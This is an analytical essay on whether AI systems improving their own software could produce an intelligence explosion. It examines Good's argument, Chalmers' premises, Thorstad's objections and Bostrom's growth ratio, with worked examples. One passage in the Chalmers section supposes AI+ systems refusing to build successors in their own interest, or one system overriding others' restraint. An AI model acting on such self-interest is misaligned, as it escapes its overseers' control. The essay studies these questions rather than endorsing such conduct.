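# Intelligence explosion in software and other non-physical domains: the arguments and their limits

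## Good's argument and what counts as a non-physical domain

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence, caused by AI systems designing more capable successors that do the same in turn. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this will happen. For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, and few academics took it up, but that has changed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to make preparing for one a priority. The group includes university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They concentrate on one version, the software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms and data while the stock of computer chips stays fixed.

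An intelligence explosion in software alone is in one way easier to believe than the general version, because feedback should be fastest in software. People can change a program in an afternoon but need more than a year to change a factory. It is also harder to believe, because computing hardware, one of the main inputs to AI research, stays fixed.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of the argument is a paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would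 fall far behind.

The first step is close to true by definition. Good had put machine design into the meaning of the word "ultraintelligent", so nobody can grant that such a machine exists and deny that it designs better than people do. The weight rests elsewhere: on whether anyone can build the first one, and on what happens after the second. (The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into numbered premises for this reason.)

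Good went on to say that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, omits this condition when he quotes the passage. The condition applies to the claim about the last invention, not to the explosion, which on Good's reasoning would follow even if the machine were disobedient. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already made the same argument more briefly and added that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Even so, the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

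Alan Turing had a similar idea before Good. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes him as saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". But Turing was describing machines that learn, and the specific mechanism of machines designing machines is Good's.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, "for what it is worth". By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which suggests that he underestimated how hard it would be. The missed dates don't test his prediction of an explosion, because he predicted one only if such a machine existed. He was more accurate about the likely design. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly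 by positive and negative reinforcement, which roughly describes how developers build AI systems now.

### What the short argument leaves open

Good's argument needs to assume that each machine improves on the last by a large enough margin. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor gains 10 points, the next one 5, the next 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, so Good's premises all hold, but no machine ever reaches 120 and there is no explosion.

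Good's argument also requires the redesigns to come quickly. Each redesign could still bring a large gain but take longer than the last, because the easy ideas are used first. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years.

The steps also have to be repeatable. An engineer who notices that a program performs every calculation twice can double its speed by removing the duplication, but only once. Other improvements make further ones possible. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine which kind it would find.

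Good did guess at the size of the steps. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since people already have a cheaper way of making human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost". Three years earlier, he had suggested that going from the latent intelligence of a small lizard to that of a human baby would multiply the cost many times, but that reaching "the baby Newton and better" would then add only a small percentage. On this view, the human range is narrow enough that a designer could pass through it almost by accident. No measurements existed to support these guesses.

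Good was also less certain than "unquestionably" suggests. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would be "merely fantastically useful", though he thought there was probably no ceiling. A bracketed editorial note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Half a century later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reframed the subject in terms of growth rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. That is the right way to frame the question, because all of the gaps above concern rates.

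### Singularity, intelligence explosion, speed explosion

Writers often use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, but the word has had several meanings. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, objected that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge, a science-fiction writer who had brought the term into print in 1983, considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity.

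Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" by strength. In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, borrowed from mathematics and physics, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. In the moderate sense, which he considers the core one, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The singularity hypothesis is about a singularity in the moderate sense.

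Arguments often confuse these meanings. Nothing in a finite world can grow without limit, which rules out the strict singularity but not the moderate one, since a process can stop well short of infinity and still far exceed human ability. Evidence that technology in general has been speeding up for centuries supports only the loose sense, because that trend could continue even if no machine ever designed another. Yudkowsky (2007) associates such evidence with a separate school of thought, "accelerating change", which typically claims that technology follows smooth and usually exponential curves.

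A speed explosion, by contrast, can happen without any increase in intelligence. The final machine might have no ideas that a human could not have had, given enough centuries. Suppose that designers need two years to double the speed of computer processors, and that machines of human ability take over the work. Once processors are twice as fast, the machines think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time, if nothing interferes, speed has passed every finite level. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out an argument of this kind in 1985.

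Chalmers therefore treats the two explosions as logically independent, but notes that they work well together. If each doubling of speed also brought a machine 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would become infinite within four years. He adds that this is physically impossible.

The speed explosion, as described, depends on manufacturing new processors, but it has a software counterpart. A programmer who rewrites an AI system to need half as many calculations doubles its speed on the same chips.

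### Physical and non-physical domains

A non-physical domain is a field in which progress consists of new information, such as a program, an algorithm or a proof, and requires no new hardware or physical experiments. A programmer who finds a faster way to search a database can test it within minutes and copy it to every machine that needs it by evening. A proof is complete once someone writes it down and checks it.

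A company can design a chip factory on a computer, but then it has to pour the concrete, install the equipment and get the production line to work. Chan and colleagues argue for watching software first largely because developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically waits on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that steps involving physical manipulation cannot speed up without limit and will dampen self-improvement.

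Drug trials have a different kind of delay, which money and robots do little to shorten. Software might propose a promising molecule in seconds, but a trial that checks whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however intelligent the people or machines running it. Chan and colleagues give a related example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to recipients one by one.

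Some fields are partly physical, and chips are the important example. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops. The first runs through software, which the paper defines to include training algorithms, enhancements made after training, artificially generated data and every other improvement besides more or better chips. The second runs through chip technology, the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. The third runs through chip production and has the longest delays because it requires new factories. Chip technology is intellectual work that produces designs, but a better design makes no computer faster until somebody manufactures the chip, so only the software loop is fully non-physical.

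Whether a domain counts as non-physical depends not only on whether it consists of information but also on where success is tested. A program that predicts how patients will respond to a drug is only information, but testing whether a new version predicts better requires data from patients. Chan and colleagues observe that AI research is well placed in this respect because AI agents can change a system, run it and see whether the change helped. They expect that progress in biology may have to rely on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

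Good did not distinguish between physical and non-physical improvement. When he considered a machine that refused to design its own replacement, an idea he had met in a science-fiction story, he answered that it could improve itself instead "by acquiring new equipment", and in the 1962 version "by becoming larger". His intelligence explosion could therefore use additional hardware. The software version rules this out, so his argument, even if sound, does not automatically apply to it.

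### Compute, efficiency and kinds of growth

Software still depends on physical hardware. A modern AI system is built from a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers over a vast quantity of data until the network's outputs improve. Inference means running the finished network to answer questions, write programs or do research. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, inference or experiments. It comes from chips that draw electricity, and a fixed stock of chips can perform only a limited number of calculations in a day.

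A new idea in software may take an afternoon to write down but much longer to produce a better system. Chan and colleagues say that current training runs can last three months or more. If every improvement required a new run, the generation time (the time the feedback loop takes to get from a system to its improved successor) would be at least that long, though developers can also improve an existing system without starting again. Testing ideas also uses compute, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces the main sceptical case about software to this need for compute.

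Better software can still get more out of the same machines. Software efficiency is how much AI capability a fixed amount of compute yields. If a stock of chips can run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher at once, for example, an algorithm that halves the compute each copy needs would let the same chips run 2,000 copies, or 1,000 copies at twice the speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, and if they cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

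Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, with or without human help. Some version of this already happens, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reserves the term "explosion" for a loop strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. Feedback alone is common and usually has no dramatic effect. For example, better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips without causing runaway progress.

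Whether a loop runs away depends on the kind of growth it produces. Each column in the table is later than the one before by the same amount of time.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | multiply by 2 each time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential | multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

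Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In super-exponential growth the factor itself rises, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. The bottom row grows this way but still has a finite value at every date. In the extreme case, singular growth, a quantity would pass every finite level before some fixed date, as processor speed does in the four-year example.

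Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, a break with the fast but fairly steady progress of recent years. This requires neither singular growth nor sustained super-exponential growth. A curve that followed the bottom row for five periods and then went flat would still have risen more than 30,000-fold.

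## Chalmers' reconstruction of the argument

In 2010 Chalmers published his version of Good's argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He numbered the premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which one is false. The journal then gathered 26 commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, an economist and others, and Chalmers replied to all of them in 2012.

He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

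- Equivalence: people will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
- Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of the three intervals. Chalmers meant these limits to be conservative compared with the predictions of enthusiasts, one of whom had expected a singularity by 2021. They also make his conclusion weaker than the claim most people now debate. For example, the amplification premise would hold even if machines took thirty years to get from AI+ to AI++, which few people would call an explosion.

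A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their existing ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, and a general loss of interest. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it, which is trivially true. If designers are unable to build better systems, one of the premises is false, but this inability doesn't count as a defeater.

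### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether such a machine would be conscious or really understand anything.

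The symposium weakened the evolutionary argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that happened almost nowhere, so the human case is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. According to the *Introduction* by the guest editor, Awret (2012), they still concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable. In his reply, Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role and based the premise mainly on brain emulation.

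Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people built the AI. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If the method was extendible, AI+ follows soon after AI, so the only open question is whether it will be. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Chalmers remarks that better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation has the same problem, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent, although emulated researchers might help to find a better method.

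Programmers, on the other hand, can improve almost any program, and people who have produced AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process. A better algorithm is purely a software gain, but extending the learning process uses more compute.

The extension premise is uncertain but fairly likely to be true, because it requires only a single small improvement on the human level. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) disputed it in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claiming that no method is extendible in Chalmers' sense unless P = NP, roughly the proposition that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe this proposition is false.

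McDermott's definition of "extendible" is too strict. It requires each improved program to efficiently solve every solvable problem of a given, growing size in one of the hardest classes, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only programs that vastly outperform people. A commenter in the forum thread *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers* quotes this rebuttal from a forthcoming book chapter and adds that McDermott agreed with it. Another reader replies that McDermott's simpler objection still stands, because Chalmers had not shown that existing methods are extendible enough.

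### The induction and the proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is where Good's own reasoning comes in. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI1 and its creator AI0, and writes δ for the margin by which AI1 is the more intelligent of the two. AI2 is then a system that AI1 creates and that exceeds AI1 by at least δ, AI3 stands in the same relation to AI2, and so on. He argues:

1. If AI+ exists, AI1 exists.
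2. If any system in the series exists, then, absent defeaters, the next one will exist too.
3. If the series never ends, it arrives at AI++.

Line 1 is true by definition, and line 3 nearly is. Endless equal steps on an arbitrary scale might not add up to the gap between a human and a superintelligence, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred. The rest of the argument is mathematical induction. If the first system exists, and each system guarantees the next, then they all exist.

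That leaves line 2, and it depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI1 is 10% more intelligent than AI0. According to the thesis, the best system that AI1 can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best that AI0 could design. The best that AI0 could design was AI1 itself, so AI1 can create a system 10% more intelligent than itself, and that system can do the same. No amount of logic will show that designers are like this. The thesis is a claim about how hard it is to make better minds, and it could be false. (It also presupposes a scale. Chalmers concedes that an argument which works on one measure of intelligence will fail on some rescaled version of it, and restricts himself to measures that fit ordinary judgement.)

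The table below shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. Both columns start at a level of 1 and gain 10% in the first generation. The middle column continues to gain 10% every generation. In the right-hand column, each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), which is the pattern Chalmers uses to illustrate how the thesis might fail.

| Generations | 10% every time | Gain halves every time |
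|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.214 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.214 |

If every generation gains 10%, the level after n generations is 1.1ⁿ, which is about 97 after 48 generations and passes 100 at the 49th. If the gain halves each generation, the level is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which rises towards a limit of about 1.21. The second machine then gains only 5%, less than δ, so it does not qualify as AI2 and the series ends at AI1.

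The columns are the same after the first generation. After the second, they are 1.21 and 1.155, a difference that a noisy test of ability might easily miss.

Diminishing gains can still produce an explosion if they shrink slowly enough. If each gain were 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on), the strict thesis would fail at every step, but the level would still pass 100 at the 65th generation and flatten out at about 17,000. Chalmers allows for something like this when he says that the thesis need not hold to infinity or for every possible system. It can hold for one kind of system, one value of δ and a limited number of steps, as long as those steps add up to superintelligence.

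The argument so far sets no timescale. To get "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, and so will design their successors faster than people designed them. With a fixed stock of chips, that speed advantage is a one-time gain unless better software makes the systems faster still. If each of the 49 generations needed a new three-month training run, the hundredfold rise would take a little over twelve years. That is soon by Chalmers' standard, but far slower than the runaway growth of the four-year speed explosion, where the intervals kept halving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies this generation time as a neglected parameter and shows that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

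### An explosion without "intelligence"

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single property, or that it can be compared between humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. H is another capacity that people care about and that increases with G. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, G will explode, and H will explode with it. In his example, G is programming ability and H is a specific reasoning ability.

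The formal version is short. Write G(x) for a system's score on the capacity, and G′(x) for the highest score of any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying if two things hold:

- People can create something better than themselves, so that G′ is greater than G at the start.
- Whenever a system a in the line of descent scores higher than a system b, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).

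Suppose people create the best system they can, and it scores δ times as high as they do. By the second condition, its G′ is at least δ times theirs. Their G′ is the system's own score, so the system can create a successor that scores at least δ times as high as it does. The same step then applies to the successor.

The link between G and H can be much looser, as long as a large enough increase in G always produces a given increase in H. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, raising G by 10% per generation would take 73 generations instead of 49.

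This version suits non-physical domains better than Good's original. Good's machine designed machines in general, and building a better machine may require a factory. A programming system is itself a program and produces programs, so the cycle of improvement can run entirely inside a computer. Chalmers notes that the recursion could in principle begin with a system well below human intelligence overall, provided it could improve itself or design better successors, though he thinks humans are the clearest example of something with that ability.

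The capacity that would have to amplify itself is the ability to do AI research, so that is a better candidate for G than programming ability, which is only one part of it. Developers now produce artificial programmers by training neural networks, which takes data, compute and research judgement as well as code. A system that is twice as good at writing accounting software therefore need not be twice as good at producing programmers.

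The distinction between G and H also separates an explosion inside software from its effects elsewhere. Most of the capacities that matter to people, such as doing science, waging war or being happy, do not amplify themselves. They can explode only to the extent that they correlate with a capacity that does, and which capacities correlate has to be measured. A partial solution is that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. Chalmers suggests that design skill probably has little to do with happiness but may have more to do with the ability to create happy systems.

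### Three classes of obstacle

Chalmers sums up the restated argument as self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation, and he sorts the ways it could fail into three corresponding kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles prevent a self-amplifying capacity from having a useful effect on other capacities. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which leave an existing capacity unused.

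One structural possibility is that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics and the theory of computation may set limits, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to arrive near one. The AI researcher Hutter was less sure in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He pointed out that a world consisting entirely of tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and no increase in speed would let anyone play more intelligently than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but using it takes far too much calculation, so players can only get closer to it.

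He then argued that the real world may be similar. With a colleague he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had turned the definition into a score between zero and one: expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the top score, and no computer can run it. Taken at face value, a ceiling on the score makes an explosion impossible. But Hutter did not know where people stand on the scale. He doubted that they are near the top and said he could not rule it out. If there is a great deal of room above them, a bounded scale is no obstacle to an explosion in the moderate sense. (Stretching the scale so that the ceiling lies at infinity would not create an explosion either, as he also showed.)

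Another structural obstacle is a failure of takeoff, in which humans are unable to create higher intelligence even though it may be possible. Chalmers answers this with his arguments for the equivalence and extension premises, which give some reason to think that people can emulate brains or write learning programs, and can then improve on them. Step-by-step improvement might still get stuck at a point from which every small change makes things worse. Chalmers replies that a mind can be changed in enormously many directions, and that a designer can also jump to a distant design that looks promising.

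Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, and his answer to them is the thinnest part of the paper. He expects that a 10% increase in ability will lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's ability by much more than 10%. His evidence is that even among humans, small differences in design capacity seem to have large results. He says the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

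But the computer Turing helped to conceive was not a better designer than Turing. The example shows that a somewhat more capable person can produce something far more valuable, while the proportionality thesis is about repeatedly producing more capable designers. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later critique by the philosopher David Thorstad classes Chalmers' case as an "observational argument" and reports that Thorstad did not find it particularly strong.

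As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects. In his reply to the symposium, he goes further. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and argues that it would be close to AI++ even if its ideas were no better than theirs. Doing five years of work in one second is a speedup of about 158 million times, before counting the hundreds of people. With no new chips, all of that speed would have to come from the chips already in use and from more efficient software.

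Chalmers is not very worried about correlation obstacles. He accepts that a self-amplifying gain in programming ability might not improve ability in science or diplomacy, and he calls the extent of the connection a substantive open question. But he suspects that enough capacities will increase together to make any explosion interesting.

Chalmers expects any obstacle to be one of manifestation, meaning that humans or AI systems could create more intelligent systems but do not. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because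 they saw that successors were against their interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued building better ones could overcome this reluctance, but one can be confident of this only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might otherwise restrain it.

Defeaters also include shortages. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of some resource, such as energy, and he counts resource limits among the circumstances that can stop systems from using their abilities. In a footnote he admits that they could equally count as a lack of the ability itself. Suppose an AI system has an idea for a better successor but not enough compute to test it. If the shortage is a defeater, the conclusion still holds, because it only describes what happens absent defeaters. If the shortage means that the system cannot create the successor, line 2 of the induction is false. For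 an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, scarce compute has to count against the premise, because otherwise the argument would assume away the main objection of sceptics about software.

### What the commentators left alone

Chalmers roughly counted four commentators as wholeheartedly in favour of the singularity, about eleven as leaning in favour, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. He included Hutter among the first four, which slightly overstates Hutter's support. Hutter thought something that deserves to be called a singularity might happen this century, but he expected it to happen on computers whose power grows hyperbolically. He concluded that a speed explosion was inevitable on such computers, but that an intelligence explosion was not.

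Only three of the seven sceptics addressed the arguments in detail. Others objected that intelligence depends on understanding, on having a body or on culture. Chalmers replied that designers can build these in, and that the reasoning applies equally to "understanding" and "intelligence". Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could far surpass Einstein and still belong to it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because IQ scores and culture were already improving and would reach AI++ eventually. Chalmers replied that at three IQ points a decade, three centuries would add 90 points, enough for AI+ at best.

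McDermott came closer to the central issue when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements converges to a limit. The objection fails against the induction, because Chalmers had defined each system in the series as better than the last by at least δ. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the next system will exist. Anyone who expects shrinking gains can accept the definition and deny that AI2 will ever exist, as in the right-hand column of the table, and Chalmers grants that this is where to challenge the argument.

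Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on it. His remark fairly describes the symposium's emphasis, but the thesis did receive some criticism there. Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued against it on the grounds that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity.

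The most useful objection came from outside the symposium, from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. The teacher offered Chalmers a parallel argument about a "superteacher", someone who has been taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could produce better teachers still, and a teaching explosion would follow. This argument has the same logic as Good's, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion, so the logic cannot be what makes Good's argument convincing. Chalmers looks for the difference in two factual assumptions. It is far from clear that anyone can train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially as the pupils approach the limits of what a brain can do.

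A defender of the singularity hypothesis can reply that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. A teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, whereas a designer can start again with a different machine. In the software-only case the designer has less freedom, because they can rewrite the whole program but can't replace the chips it runs on.

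## Philosophical objections to sustained growth

Good's argument can succeed for machines where it fails for teachers only if machines can keep making large improvements. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes that assumption. He accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI systems may come close to the human level, but denies that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to far surpass humans.

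### A claim about sustained growth

Thorstad interprets the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate. This growth is supposed to continue until a break in human history, after which humanity's fate depends on machines. He cites defenders who put the end point at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

Exponential growth of 2% a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase, and even doubling every two years takes 20 years. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. Thorstad's main example is a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

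A curve like this can fit past growth well even if growth later slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In the 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

People disagree about how long growth must last to count as an intelligence explosion. In the comments on a forum user's summary of the paper, a reader asked why an explosion would need more than a few days. A defender of the paper answered that a short burst would be like population growth, impressive but not a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents in the world, regardless of what happens to growth afterwards. For practical purposes the reader is right. An obstacle that stopped growth at a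 thousand times the human level would rule out unlimited growth but not an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that defenders of sustained growth bear a heavy burden of proof, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Defenders therefore have to do more than show that such growth is possible. This argument supports low confidence in sustained growth, but it does not identify anything that would slow that growth.

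One commenter in the thread questioned the low starting point, arguing that world economic growth has looked roughly hyperbolic over the very long run, so it would not be extraordinary for the pattern to continue. But rising population drove much of that acceleration, and population growth has since slowed.

Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper (Thorstad 2022), then softened this to "undersupported" in the abstract of the published version, which has the same title. He still writes in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His arguments don't establish that the hypothesis is false, because it could lack support and still be true.

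### Why growth might slow

Thorstad's other four reasons are obstacles to growth. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. He accepts that AI researchers would handle large stocks of knowledge better than people do, but argues that the shortage of easy fish doesn't depend on who is fishing. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) adds that the subject may also get harder. It quotes Allen and Greaves, who wrote in 2011 of a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper people go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it.

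The usual reply is that research effort can grow faster than difficulty. Suppose each doubling of ability takes 50% more research than the last, but also doubles the amount of research done per year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, it would take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough. Thorstad notes that some models built by defenders include falling research productivity. He treats this as a concession, but it also shows that falling productivity alone does not rule out an explosion.

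*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the reply in economic terms. Growth is hyperbolic if doubling every input more than doubles output and producers can expand every input by reinvesting output. The second condition fails when the stock of chips is fixed, because producers cannot expand that input. Extra AI researchers then have to come from software that needs less compute per researcher.

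Thorstad next argues that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. If a process has ten steps of equal length and nine become instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster. This arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion than his, since a tenfold speedup still fits ten years of research into one. The slow step may also be avoidable. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a rational agent will look for a way around whatever is holding it back, unlike a heap of uranium bricks, which will not push out a rod that absorbs its neutrons. A programmer can often replace a slow algorithm, but it is harder to see a way around a long training run.

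Physical constraints, such as transistors only about ten atoms wide, matter less for the software version of the hypothesis than for the general one, because the software version already assumes that chips do not improve. A physical limit on what existing chips can do would rule out unlimited growth, but it would rule out an explosion only if today's software were already close to that limit.

Thorstad's fifth reason, that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs, would be the most damaging if it held. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more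 intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence needs super-exponential growth in the inputs. The objection also applies to an intelligence explosion in software alone, because doubling software efficiency has much the same effect as doubling compute.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither Elo points nor odds of winning measure the ability to design AI systems. Thorstad fairly invites defenders to propose a better measure, but he needs one too to claim that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.

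### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom divides the problem into two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

If a system at level 100 does as much research in a year as 100 people, and each further point takes 20 researcher-years, it gains five points a year, or 5%. At level 200 it does the work of 200 people, and its growth depends on how many researcher-years a further point takes by then.

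| Cost of a point at level 200 | Points gained per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 researcher-years (halved) | 20 | 10% |
| 20 researcher-years (unchanged) | 10 | 5% |
| 40 researcher-years (doubled) | 5 | 2.5% |

If the effort needed to gain each point never changes, growth is exponential. If it doubles whenever the system's level doubles, growth is linear, at five points a year indefinitely. Bostrom's model uses the top row, where that effort falls as the system improves, so its growth is hyperbolic.

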